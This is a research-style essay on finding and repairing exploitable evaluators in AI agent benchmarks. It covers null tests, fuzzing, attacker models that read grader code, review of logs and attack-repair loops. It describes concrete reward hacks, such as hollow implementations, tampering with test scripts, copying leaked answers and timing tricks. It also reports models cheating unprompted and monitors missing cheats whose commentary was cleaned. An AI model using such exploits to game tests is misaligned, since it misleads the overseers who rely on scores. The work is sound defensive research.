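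Null tests can find real flaws in benchmarks. OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, which the agent should report as impossible. Its evaluator checked only that the agent's last action on these tasks was to declare failure, so an agent that always declared failure passed 30 tasks. One check in FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of workplace tasks, accepted any message from the agent. In WebArena, one long fixed answer full of numbers and common words passed 52 of 812 tasks even after a round of repairs. Wang and colleagues report all three flaws. A builder could have found them in an afternoon by testing a few candidates that always give the same answer.

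Simple candidates can also reveal faults that attackers miss. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them by scaling the numbers, adding noise, shuffling rows or cutting the file short. This produced 780 wrong outputs without a language model, and five of the 40 graders accepted at least one that was clearly wrong. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks when the locations of the best results were replaced by "not a number". Earlier attacks by Sonnet 5.5 had not exploited any of the five.

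A set of simple candidates can indicate which evaluators models will learn to exploit in training. Before training any model, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations for 60 access decisions and controlled which features each explanation named. Some were faithful, while others were padded, gave no reasons or stated the wrong decision. They then counted how often each evaluator preferred the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The evaluator that checked only the decision preferred the worse explanation 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. The one that rewarded padding did so 20.8% of the time, and models trained on it learned to pad. The audit, together with a short pilot run to see whether the reward hit its maximum too early, predicted what kind of damage each evaluator would do.

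But that audit relied on exact ground truth, which builders rarely have. An evaluator whose copy of the access rule lacked one important clause misjudged 10% of all possible requests. Someone without the correct rule could have run the same candidates and seen nothing wrong.

Simple candidates also tend to expose only part of the problem. The constant declaration of failure passes 8% of OSWorld's 369 tasks, while the combined exploits that Wang and colleagues report pass all of them. A builder who repaired those 30 tasks and stopped would have left 339 open. (The WebArena figure of 52 comes from the repaired version, so it is not comparable in the same way. Before the repairs, an exploit that read the reference answers passed all 812.)

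An exploit is also easier to call shallow once it is known. The SWE-bench file is only nine lines long, but to think of it, a builder has to know that the testing software loads such files automatically and notice that the benchmark does not remove them. Once the trick is published, every builder should add it to the standard candidates, where it will catch the same flaw in other benchmarks. This growing list of known exploits is valuable, but it will always lack the newest ones.

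Some exploits, even simple ones, can't go on a standard list because they depend on what one task's tests happen to check. SWE-bench Pro V2 came out after 404 hours of repairs, and Rajan still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One was supposed to rewrite database queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments the tests tried.

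The objection is therefore right that builders should use a richer set of null tests next, since it takes little effort and should catch more exploits, but the evidence doesn't support "most". If the richer set raised the catch rate from one eighth to one half, the probability that an evaluator is exploitable after passing would still be 0.33, down from 0.47.

Builders who do much more than a null test still find faults later. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents with reinforcement learning, describes an audit of every training environment before launch. During training, the team still merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. Not all of these were for exploits, and simple checks would have caught some of the faults, such as 982 tasks in one public collection that lacked the reference programs they needed, and problems with no text in another. Other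 environments leaked the answer, one by revealing the names of hidden tests in its feedback and another by keeping the correct fix in the project's version history. A null test misses both leaks because an empty answer doesn't use the feedback or the history, so it scores zero.

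## Searching an evaluator for exploits with a strong optimizer

To find flaws such as leaked answers, the builder needs a candidate that looks for them. In adversarial probing, the builder runs an optimizer against the evaluator on purpose, before anybody relies on the scores, and examines whatever passes without doing the task. There are four main forms, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Mutated wrong answers come from a script that takes plausible answers and damages them in known ways. The builder needs a list of kinds of damage and a way to tell that the result is wrong. These candidates are much closer to correct answers than an empty file is.
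- A blind attacker is a model that sees the task and has orders to raise the score without doing the work. It needs a sealed-off computer, and somebody has to sort its exploits from its honest solutions. It can invent exploits that are on nobody's list and carry out several steps in a row.
- A source-aware attacker has the same orders but can also read the evaluator's code, so it can aim at checks that the task description doesn't mention.
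- A trial run uses the real optimizer. The builder starts training, stops early and reads the top-scoring candidates. This usually costs the most, but it can reach exploits that take thousands of small steps, and it doesn't depend on anyone telling the model to cheat.

### Fuzzing with a loose and a strict evaluator

Software testers call the scripted approach fuzzing. They feed a program many odd inputs and often only check for crashes. An evaluator that accepts a wrong answer doesn't crash, so the tester needs another way to detect the error. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray sends every generated answer to two evaluators for the same task, one loose and one strict. If the loose one accepts an answer that the strict one rejects, the answer is probably an exploit.

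For arithmetic, for example, the loose evaluator grades the first number in the text, while the strict one grades only a number marked as the final answer. A response that gives the right number first but marks a wrong one as final passes the loose evaluator and fails the strict one.

Ray wrote three loose evaluators with deliberate faults and ran each pair ten times on generated answers. The tool calls in the table are structured messages an agent sends to request an action from another program, such as scheduling a meeting.

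| Task | Wrong answers per run | Share the loose evaluator accepted | Share the strict evaluator accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Short programs | 100 | 0.56 | 0 |

Ray planted the faults and aimed the damage at them, so these rates were likely to be high and are not estimates for evaluators in general.

Ray ran a simple search that picked answers from a fixed pool of templates and received only the reward as feedback. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 math trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in all of them. This speed mostly reflects how many exploits the pool contained. If three quarters of a pool are exploits, two random draws will include at least one about 94% of the time.

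A loose evaluator can be useful even when a strict one exists, because the strict one may reject valid answers in an unusual format or take too many resources to run on every answer. Ray therefore inspects disagreements between the two instead of assuming that the strict evaluator is right. The method can't detect a fault that both evaluators share, because they then agree.

Ray also tried three existing open-source checkers. The first, math-verify, accepted ten of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right value somewhere in the text but lacked the final-answer marker, so accepting them was a fault only if the task requires the marker. A second checker, built on the algebra library SymPy, rejected those ten and still accepted all 40 correct answers. The third, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it failed to parse any of them. The run therefore never tested its rules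 about content, and a zero on a null test can have the same cause.

All of this ran in plain Python on a local machine without a graphics processor, so limited computing power is no reason to skip it. The search is limited mainly by its list of mutations. When Ray fed successful cases back in for another round, the share of exploit candidates rose to 100% for all three tasks, but only because the loop kept working on faults it had already found.

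### Blind attacks on command-line tasks

A model can look for faults that nobody has listed. For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,860 tasks for command-line agents from five public collections, including SETA and two versions of Terminal-Bench. They added an instruction to each task telling the agent to get past the evaluator without solving the task. More than 40,000 blind attempts found apparent exploits in 395 tasks. The researchers then attacked those tasks more thoroughly with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and confirmed exploits in 331.

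Most of the exploits were not very sophisticated. Of the 3,632 successful runs in the second round, 62% used a hollow implementation, which passes every test but contains no real logic. In 29% the agent made up the expected output, and in 12% it replaced or altered system programs. (One run can belong to several categories.)

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples. In one task, the agent had to write a script that diagnoses failing disks. Its script ignored the diagnostic data and relied on the names of the test files, which revealed which disks were healthy. In another, the agent had to write a script that copies a disk image. Its script instead gave the existing file a second name, and the evaluator accepted this because it checked only that the copy existed and matched the original byte for byte.

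### Sorting exploits from real solutions

A model told to cheat sometimes solves the task legitimately, and its pass is then no evidence of a flaw in the evaluator. In Ray's experiments, the strict evaluator separates genuine solutions from exploits, but the terminal tasks have none. The researchers therefore gave a language-model judge the record of each attempt, its reward and the evaluator's output. They told the judge to count a genuine solution as legitimate even if the agent had been told to cheat. Copying leaked answers, tampering with test inputs and producing hollow output count as exploits if they earn reward.

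Of the 4,848 runs that passed in the second round, the judge marked 75% as exploits. These runs were all on tasks where the first round had already found an apparent exploit, so the share would probably be lower for randomly selected tasks. The share also differs greatly between models, as the counts published by Bercovich and colleagues show.

| Attacker | Attempts | Passed | Exploits, as a share of attempts | Exploits, as a share of passes |
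|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 87% | 45% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 71% | 69% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 70% | 61% | 87% |

Opus 4.6 ranks first among the attackers by passes, but nearly half of its passes came from doing the task honestly. It therefore ranks last once the judge removes those solutions.

The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks in which the judge had flagged at least one exploit, and found no false alarms. If those tasks were a random sample, the rule of three would put the false-alarm rate below about 6%, but the first 49 may not be random. The researchers report no similar check of the passes that the judge called legitimate, so the number of exploits it missed is unknown.

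It is sometimes unclear whether a run should count as an exploit. *Terminal Wrench* distinguishes serious exploits from non-serious ones, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which uses the same data, notes that the exploit runs include both. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues instead counted an attack as successful if it reported at least a twelvefold speedup. They chose twelve over ten to exclude a few programs that gained speed by using less exact arithmetic, which is arguably legitimate.

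The judge also catches more exploits when attackers explain what they are doing. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each run looked, and set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of the exploits when it saw the agent's full commentary, 62% when the researchers rewrote the commentary to remove mentions of cheating, and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. An agent that cheats without being told to has less reason to announce it, so telling exploits from honest runs is probably easier in an audit than in ordinary use.

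### Did the exploits increase, or only the count?

The same research group has published three totals for this audit, and they don't agree.

| | April 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the audit | 1,860 | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Exploitable tasks | 331 | 323 | 409 |
| of which in SETA | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| Exploitable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 14 | 13 | 47 |
| Runs judged to be exploits | 3,632 | 3,632 | 3,632 |

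The task counts differ because some collections overlap, and 1,968 counts 108 shared tasks twice. In their June paper, Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from the exploitable tasks but not from the total. Removing them from the total as well raises the share of exploitable tasks from 16% to 17%.

Double counting can't explain the jump to 409, or 22%, because the April paper's total is only 348 even with duplicates included. The October total also exceeds the 395 tasks that entered the second round. All 86 additional tasks since June come from outside SETA.

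Zeng and colleagues report the same three attacking models, 4,848 passes and 3,632 exploits as the June paper, so there is no sign of a new round of attacks. They may have counted tasks differently, for instance by including exploits from the first round. But their account of the audit doesn't explain the change, and it places the exploits in 409 tasks, while the April paper places the same number of exploits in 331. The counting evidently changed, but the papers don't say what else, if anything, changed.

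Other evidence suggests that the June figure was too low. In a later experiment, Zhong and colleagues used 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, 28 of which their audit had found exploitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked all 77 blind, with three attempts each, and passed at least once on 43. Some of those passes may have been honest solutions, but they would have to account for 15 of the 43 tasks to bring the count down to 28, and the judge marked only 10% of passing attacks in that experiment as legitimate. This makes the figure of 13 exploitable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 hard to believe, though it does not confirm 47 out of 89.

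Both figures are for a superseded version of that benchmark. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review.

### Attackers that read the evaluator's code

An agent under evaluation normally can't read the evaluator's code, so an attacker that can read it has an unrealistic advantage. Zhong and colleagues give their attacker this advantage deliberately, to compensate for it being weaker than models that may come later. On KernelBench task 046, it was hard to tell how much the code had helped because two successes had no proper comparison. Zeng and colleagues have since made that comparison on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks with the original evaluators, before any repair, making three attempts per task in each condition.

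| Attacker | Blind, successful attempts | Source-aware, successful attempts | Blind, tasks exploited | Source-aware, tasks exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 99.3% | 87.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 83.3% | 37.3% | 95.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest of the three attackers without the code, succeeded more often with it than Opus 5 did without it, so on these tasks access to the code helped more than a better model did. The percentages don't show how common exploitable tasks are, because the researchers chose tasks that a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could exploit. Access to the code helped less on 53 KernelBench tasks, where it raised Gemini's success rate per attempt from 51% to 64%.

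BenchJack, the auditor that Wang and colleagues built, applies source access to a whole benchmark at once. A coding agent works through three stages:

1. In reconnaissance, it sets up the benchmark, finds the scoring functions and maps every point where the evaluator handles something that the tested agent controls.
2. In the flaw scan, it compares this map with the eight classes of flaw and records the place and severity of each suspected flaw. Ordinary code scanners help with patterns that a text search can find, but they are poor at finding mistakes in logic.
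3. In exploit construction, it writes a program that aims for the highest possible score without solving anything, runs it on the benchmark and revises it.

The third stage makes the result easy to check because anyone can run the program and see the score, whereas a list of suspected flaws needs an expert reader. The exploit has to run through the benchmark's official entry point with a default or minimal agent, and it may use only information and actions that a model would have during a real evaluation. BenchJack can read everything while it looks for an exploit, but the finished exploit can't depend on that access.

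Under these rules, BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving any task. It also listed 219 distinct flaws. The flaw count is weaker evidence, because some flaws can be exploited only in combination with others.

Attacks of this kind are now cheap. In one comparison, Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 45 attack calls per task, followed by one repair, all with Luna. They estimate the model charges at $25.41 for 105 tasks, or 24 cents each, excluding some costs such as preparation and some of the judging. An attack that can read the evaluator costs little more than a blind one, so a builder who can afford one can usually afford both.

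### Agents without orders to cheat

An attacker told to cheat reveals what an evaluator would accept, which can be very different from what an ordinary agent will submit. Zhong and colleagues collected eight exploits that people had found in Terminal-Bench and explained them to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most effective one, tampering with the test script, succeeded in 87% of attempts on the original evaluators. Yet the researchers say that agents had not used any of the eight in the wild.

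A builder can read the logs of agents' ordinary runs to learn what they do without such orders. In late 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, used a language model to search its old evaluation logs for cheating. Human reviewers confirmed each successful case that CAISI reported, but the tool may have missed others. Reviewing logs requires no attacker and uses runs that the evaluator's owner has already paid for, but it can find only exploits that some agent has already tried.

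Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. Of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by fitting its code to the tests or removing existing checks, and o3 passed two by looking up a newer version of the code. The reviewers confirmed neither kind of success for the other three models. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles whose answers are secret strings, GPT-5 found three solutions online and o3 found one.

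CVE-Bench instructs agents to attack a server through a particular known weakness, but checks only whether the intended damage occurs. Five models caused the damage in other ways on some of the 15 tasks, though nobody had asked them to look for loopholes. GPT-4o, for instance, overwhelmed a server with endless random data instead of using the weakness. Several models found the same loopholes on the same tasks.

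Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. Every model in CAISI's Cybench comparison tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, and none guessed correctly. All five models tested on SWE-bench Verified edited test files on at least one task, but this gained them nothing because the benchmark restores those files before scoring. The low success rate is therefore partly due to effective checks, and the same models would presumably have cheated successfully more often on a benchmark without them.

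Other reported cheating rates are much higher. Zhong and colleagues cite METR's finding that o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Wang and colleagues note that IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose makers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' version histories.

The objection to instructed attackers is therefore sound when the goal is to measure how inflated a leaderboard is. An audit that finds exploits on half the tasks doesn't show that half the scores are false, and transcript review is a better way to measure the inflation. The objection is weaker for an evaluator that will serve as a training reward, because training can make a rare behavior common. An exploit that agents rarely use today is still worth finding if its first success would earn full reward.

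*SimHack* (2026) found that the initial rate of cheating is not a reliable predictor of when exploits will come to dominate a training run, because the outcome also depends on how the training unfolds.

### A trial run with the real optimizer

A trial training run gives more direct evidence about what training will exploit. Through such a run, Froger and colleagues discovered that code-like text could overwhelm Gaia2's judge. An instructed attacker might have thought of this exploit, but the trained agent could reach it without planning to, by making its messages a little more complicated each time.

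The builder needs a working training setup and someone to read its output. The choice of which candidates to read greatly affects how many exploits that person finds. Suppose a trial run produces 10,000 candidates, of which 20 are exploits, all among the 100 with the highest scores. A random sample of 50 from the whole run would include an exploit about one time in ten, while a random sample of 50 from the top 100 would include ten exploits on average.

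Many evaluators only pass or fail a candidate, so the builder can't pick out the highest-scoring candidates to read. The builder can instead look at what the evaluator has newly started to accept. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, a panel of stronger models re-examined the items credited since the previous checkpoint. Without a second check like this, a trial run shows only that the reward went up.

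Stopping early saves money but can miss exploits that appear late, as a short trial would have in the train-sorting experiment. To address this, *SimHack* learns how cheating spreads from task to task in a small number of complete training runs, then simulates runs with other settings, such as a larger model or a different order of tasks. Its predictions of when cheating would take over were reasonably accurate, and it mostly ranked the settings correctly. Because it learns from cheating that occurred in the earlier runs, it presumably can't predict an exploit that none of them contained. For exploits that did occur, it can identify the tasks from which cheating is most likely to spread, so the builder can repair or remove them before the full run.

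## Repairing an evaluator and attacking it again

Once an audit has found an exploit, the builder can add a check that rejects it. The new check removes only the candidates it catches, which may be a small part of the exploit region. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray tightened a loose evaluator for tool calls one check at a time and scored the same 500 wrong calls after each step. The number accepted fell from 437 to 374, 187, 124, 62 and then zero. In arithmetic, the evaluator accepted 28 of 120 wrong answers both before and after Ray added a check for contradictory answers. A count of zero applies only to the wrong answers in the pool, because nobody searched for new ones that the tightened evaluator would accept.

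### A fresh attack on a patched benchmark

Wang and colleagues searched for new exploits after repairing the benchmarks. They gave a coding agent BenchJack's working exploit and list of flaws for each benchmark, and the agent patched the benchmark. Almost all of the old exploits then failed, so a builder who reran only those would have concluded that the benchmarks were repaired. But when they ran BenchJack afresh on the patched versions, it found new exploits. The hack rate (the share of tasks that an exploit passes) fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

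Wang and colleagues blame the design of the benchmarks that remained exploitable. If the agent and the evaluator share a machine, a patch can protect one file or program, but the agent can tamper with another, so they conclude that no code patch can fix the problem. Four benchmarks improved (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), which they attribute to stronger isolation, deterministic scoring and structured output. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fit SWE-bench Pro well, since the same paper lists poor isolation among that benchmark's main flaws.

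The researchers repeated the attack and the patch for three rounds on these four benchmarks. The hack rate fell in every round and ended below 10%, reaching zero on WebArena and OSWorld. They had picked these four because a single patch had worked well there, so the result is only weak evidence about the others. The loop also included no honest attempts at the tasks, so it could not distinguish a good patch from one that made the evaluator reject every candidate, which would also have brought the hack rate to zero.

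### Attacker, repairer and honest solver

The loop that Zhong and colleagues published in June 2026 adds an honest solver. Before it starts, the solver tries the unmodified task up to four times, and the researchers drop any task it cannot pass. Each round then has three steps:

1. The attacker receives the task, orders to pass without doing it, and read-only access to the evaluator's code. It has three attempts, and after a failure it sees a summary of what it tried and why that failed.
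2. The repairer receives the record of the successful attack and the evaluator's code. It may edit the tests and the files that build the task's environment, but not the task description or the reference solution. If it thinks the attacker solved the task legitimately, it can say so and leave the evaluator alone.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly on the patched version. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch, and the repairer tries again on the same exploit with the record of the failure.

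The loop stops when all three attacks in a round fail, when the repairer has called three attacks in a row legitimate, or after ten rounds. The attacker loses access to the code after round eight, so the last rounds resemble the blind attacks that the evaluator will face in use.

Tasks that share evaluation code can share repairs. When a repairer fixes a general weakness, such as a timer that candidates can tamper with, it adds the fix to a common pool, and the repairers on other tasks import it. Rounds spent importing fixes do not count toward the ten rounds.

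Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, both attacked and repaired the evaluators. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired evaluators with stronger models. For KernelBench, they used task 001, square matrix multiplication, because all 100 tasks at that level have the same evaluator. Gemini 3.1 Pro received descriptions of 15 published exploits and wrote 133 attacks from them. Of these attacks, 62% succeeded against the original evaluator, and none succeeded from round eight on. When Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked without the descriptions, the repairs reduced its success rate from 76% of attempts to zero. They reduced Claude Opus 4.7's from 61% to zero. All the repairs in task 001's final evaluator came from thirteen other tasks.

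The researchers collected the attacks once and rescored the same programs against every version of the evaluator. They argue that an attacker without feedback would have submitted the same programs to each version. That is true of a single submission, but an optimizer that sees its scores would have adapted to each repair.

### The reference solution that missed a broken method

The loop's final KernelBench evaluator also rejected every honest program in the test, and the researchers had to correct it afterward. To save money, they had used the reference solution in place of an honest solver. Most people who write fast code for these tasks submit it through one standard function in PyTorch, the software library the tasks use, as the task instructions show. The reference solution never calls that function, so it still passed when the repairers blocked the function along with some exploits,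 and nothing in the loop revealed the problem.

| Evaluator for task 001 | Attacks based on known exploits that passed | Honest attempts that passed, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Honest attempts that passed, Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 98% | 90% |
| Final, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, after the correction | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The function had stopped working because it inspects the code that called it. Some exploits use the same kind of inspection to reach the evaluator's data, so the repairers had blocked it for all programs. In round 11 (counting the rounds spent importing fixes), one repairer happened to test its work on a program that used the standard function, saw the program fail and narrowed the block. Gemini's honest pass rate rose to 94%, but Opus's rose only to 22%. Opus tended to set up its own connection to a mathematics library, and another repair ran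 each timed trial in a new thread, which made such connections invalid. In the next two rounds, the loop reimported the broad block from other tasks and overwrote the narrower one.

For the correction, the researchers showed the repairer one honest program that failed and asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass. They made the same edit to the version from round five, which had accepted 5% of the attacks based on known exploits and none of Gemini's honest programs. After the edit, it accepted 98% of the honest programs and 41% of the attacks, so most of its apparent security had come from rejecting nearly everything.

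### What the June loop cost on Terminal-Bench

For Terminal-Bench, the researchers used a real solver, again Gemini 3 Flash, on 77 tasks. In unhinted attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro received neither the code nor any description of known exploits. These attacks passed in 39% of attempts before the repairs and 17% after, or 32% and 13% excluding passes that a judge found to be legitimate solutions. The eight exploits that people had found were harder to stop, and their success rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

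The legitimate pass rate fell too, from 76.1% to 65.2% of attempts, so the repaired evaluators rejected about one in seven of the solutions that would have passed before. In one task, the agent has to debug a program for logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The repairer added tests that compared the program's intermediate calculations with those of a reference. These tests blocked programs that falsely reported finishing the calculation, but they also rejected legitimate ones that added regularization, a standard way to keep a model from fitting its data too closely.

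Zhong and colleagues also ran the loop without the shared pool and with a blind attacker. The table gives shares of attempts. Its starting figures combine three runs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Version of the loop | Unhinted attacks | Known exploits | Legitimate pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 42.3% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
| Attacker reads the code, shared repairs | 16.9% | 39.5% | 64.8% |
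| Attacker reads the code, no sharing | 24.0% | 45.9% | 72.6% |
| Blind attacker, shared repairs | 22.3% | 56.2% | 77.0% |

The version that blocked the most attacks also rejected the most honest work. With a blind attacker in the loop, the known exploits succeeded more often after the repairs than before. The rise in these figures could be chance, but after a judge removed legitimate solutions, the success rate rose from 42.9% to 50.7%, which is unlikely to be chance. Repairs can therefore enlarge the exploit region. The blind attacker had never tried exploits of the known type, so nobody had repaired the weaknesses behind them. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the repairs also added scripts that these exploits could take over.

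Some tasks cannot be repaired by changing the evaluator. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Overwriting and then deleting the file looks the same from inside the task's container as an ordinary deletion.

### Moving the grading to a separate sandbox

Terminal-Bench originally ran its tests on the same machine where the agent had worked. Wang and colleagues thought no patch could fix this kind of design, and in October 2026 Zeng and colleagues automated the redesign. Their system runs the reference solution in a throwaway copy of the task's environment, records which files change, and uses that record to list the outputs. After an agent finishes, the system copies only the listed files into a fresh sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that contains the tests, and grades them there.

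The loop of attacks and repairs starts after this separation. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker model, ran the loop on Terminal-Bench and could change both the tests and the list of outputs. The researchers measured the effect on the 102 tasks they had used to compare blind and source-aware attackers. The table shows the success rate per attempt for Claude Opus 5, the stronger model.

| Evaluator | Unhinted attacks | Attacks with descriptions of known exploits | Legitimate pass rate |
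|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 93.1% |
| After separation | 30.1% | 18.3% | 94.4% |
| After the loop | 12.1% | 5.2% | 91.2% |

Separation removed exploits that depend on altering the machine where the tests run, because the tests now run in a fresh sandbox with the original programs and no leftover processes. All eight known exploits alter the machine, for example by replacing a program that the tests call or by leaving a process running to overwrite the result.

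What remained were exploits carried in the output itself. A made-up report can cross into the sandbox like a real one. The first list of outputs was also generous and usually included the agent's whole working directory, so doctored test files could cross too. The loop shortened the lists and added checks on what the outputs do. This removed 18 of the remaining 30 percentage points, 17 of them in the first five of 15 rounds. (An attacker that can read the repaired code still does far better.)

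Running the loop without separation left unhinted attacks at 33.3% and known exploits at 82.0%. The 82.0% figure supports Wang and colleagues' view that patches alone do little for a shared environment.

On KernelBench, a separate container is not enough because the evaluator has to run the submitted program to time it. The researchers therefore also moved the timer out of the process that runs the program. Together, these two changes cut Opus 5's unhinted success from 93.1% to 3.1% of attempts, and the loop eliminated the remaining successes.

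One KernelBench task, which averages numbers across a large grid, shows how exploits and repairs alternate. In the first attack, the candidate overwrote the stored reference results with zeros and returned zeros. After the repairer blocked this, the next candidate read the stored results and returned them. The repairer then made the candidate run before the results existed, so the attacker altered the reference program instead. After the repairer protected the reference program, a candidate gave correct answers during the correctness check and quick zeros during timing. The repairer then checked every timed answer. The next candidate computed the answer once and reused it, because each timed run had the same input, so the repairer supplied a new input for every run. The original evaluator could be exploited without any of the last three attacks, so a one-time audit would probably have missed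 them.

### One repair from a stored set of attacks

A cheaper method is to collect many attacks first and repair the evaluator once. Zeng and colleagues gave the repairer, all at once, up to 15 successful attacks on the separated evaluator, which cost about 24 cents per task. They tried this with and without the validation checks that the full loop applies to each patch.

| Method | Unhinted attacks by Opus 5 | Legitimate pass rate |
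|---|---|---|
| Separation only | 30.1% | 94.4% |
| One repair, validated | 24.5% | 93.8% |
| One repair, not validated | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Loop after two rounds | 18.3% | 92.8% |
| Loop after 15 rounds | 12.1% | 91.2% |

Both single repairs stopped fewer attacks than the full loop, and the unvalidated one also rejected many more honest solutions. The stored attacks all targeted the same version of the evaluator, so none could reveal a weakness in the repair. In a task about Astropy, a software library for astronomers, the single repair added good new tests but still relied on a comparison function that a candidate could disable. In the loop, an attacker disabled that function after the first repair. The repairer wrote a replacement function, the attacker overwrote it, and the repairer then built the comparisons directly into the tests.

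The full loop also cost about six times as much, at $1.45 per task in model charges, and the researchers acknowledge that the extra computing may explain part of its advantage. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because two rounds of the loop, with at most six attack attempts per task, already matched the unvalidated repair on attacks while keeping almost ten percentage points more of the honest solutions.

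### Protecting honest solutions

The October loop reduced Opus 5's legitimate pass rate on Terminal-Bench by only 1.9 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro allows the fairest comparison with the June loop because both studies used it. Its legitimate pass rate fell by 10.9 points in June and 1.6 in October, although the two sets of tasks differ.

The June loop accepted a patch after one honest attempt. In October a patch had to pass three checks:

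- A model reviews the patch and blocks it if it weakens or hides tests, or demands more precision than the task does.
- The system replays a stored collection of legitimate solutions, including the reference, and every one must still pass.
- A solver attempts the task afresh, seeing only the original instructions. If it passes, its solution joins the collection for later rounds.

Replaying stored solutions checks that a repaired evaluator still accepts several known ways of doing a task. The fresh attempt can catch a repair that breaks a way nobody has stored. In a task about building an image classifier, the repairer shortened the list of outputs, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. The fresh solver's program then failed because it needed a second file that was no longer on the list. The repairer restored the file and kept its new checks against cheating.

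When the researchers removed all three checks, Opus 5's legitimate pass rate fell to 71.2%. Removing only replay lowered it to 87.6%, while removing only the fresh attempt left it at 91.5%, slightly above the full loop. The checks therefore overlap on average, and replay contributes most. The evidence for the fresh attempt comes from cases like the image classifier. A builder who measured only attacks would have thought the loop without checks was better, because unhinted attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time instead of 12.1%.

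Evaluators can be tested on deliberately varied solutions as well as those a solver happens to find. *RoboDx* (2026), which tests agents on faults in robot software, checks its evaluator with "equivalent repairs", correct fixes that differ from the reference. *RoboDx* replaced one hidden test that had rejected a correct repair.

The loss is not always as small as it was in October. On 155 SETA tasks, the same method lowered the legitimate pass rate by 3.9 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.0 for Opus 5 and 8.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sol also did best on the other two benchmarks. One possible reason is that Luna, which supplied the fresh solutions on SETA, belongs to the same model family as Sol and may solve tasks in similar ways. But Gemini was also the weakest of the three at the start, so stricter tests might have affected it most anyway.

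### When the search is meant to surprise

A loss of two percentage points matters little on a leaderboard, but it can matter much more in a search such as AlphaEvolve's, which aims to find valid solutions that nobody expected. Suppose 1% of valid solutions are unusual, and the repaired evaluator rejects 40% of those but only 2% of the rest. Overall, it rejects about 2.4% of valid solutions, which looks harmless despite the heavy loss of unusual ones.

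The October checks offer little protection here. Replay covers only solutions already found, and a fresh attempt covers only the approach the solver takes. Opus 4.7's KernelBench programs were not exotic, yet most failed in round 11 because they differed from Gemini's in one technical choice. The judge may also mistake an unusual solution for an exploit. The repairer then receives it as something to block, and the stored collection contains nothing similar that would reveal the error.

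How likely a repair is to rule out unusual but valid solutions depends on what it changes. When Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines in their triangle problem with a proven bound, they measured the intended quantity more accurately and ruled out no valid graph. By contrast, the logistic-regression tests required a particular method, and the KernelBench repairs banned a tool that both legitimate programs and exploits used. For a search meant to find surprising solutions, repairs that measure the result more accurately are preferable to repairs that restrict how a candidate reaches it.

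The harm from wrong acceptances and wrong rejections also depends on how the evaluator is used. A mathematical search usually ends with a few candidates that people will check, so a wrong acceptance may only waste a day, but a wrong rejection may lose the discovery. In reinforcement learning, nobody reads most of the answers, and each wrong acceptance makes similar answers more likely. A repair that is too strict for discovery may therefore be right for training.

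A discovery search still has to close known exploits. An optimizer that finds one will keep improving it, as AlphaEvolve did with its irregular functions, and may never return to legitimate candidates. A builder can use the repaired evaluator to guide the search, run the old one alongside it, and have a person review high-scoring candidates that only the old one accepts. Most will probably be exploits, but any valid solution that the repairs have ruled out should be among them.

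## What it shows when a strong attacker finds nothing

After enough repairs to the evaluator, an attacker may find no exploit. This shows only that one attacker, with a particular skill level, knowledge and budget, failed to find one. It doesn't show that the evaluator now rejects wrong candidates in general, and neither does a row of zeros on a null test.

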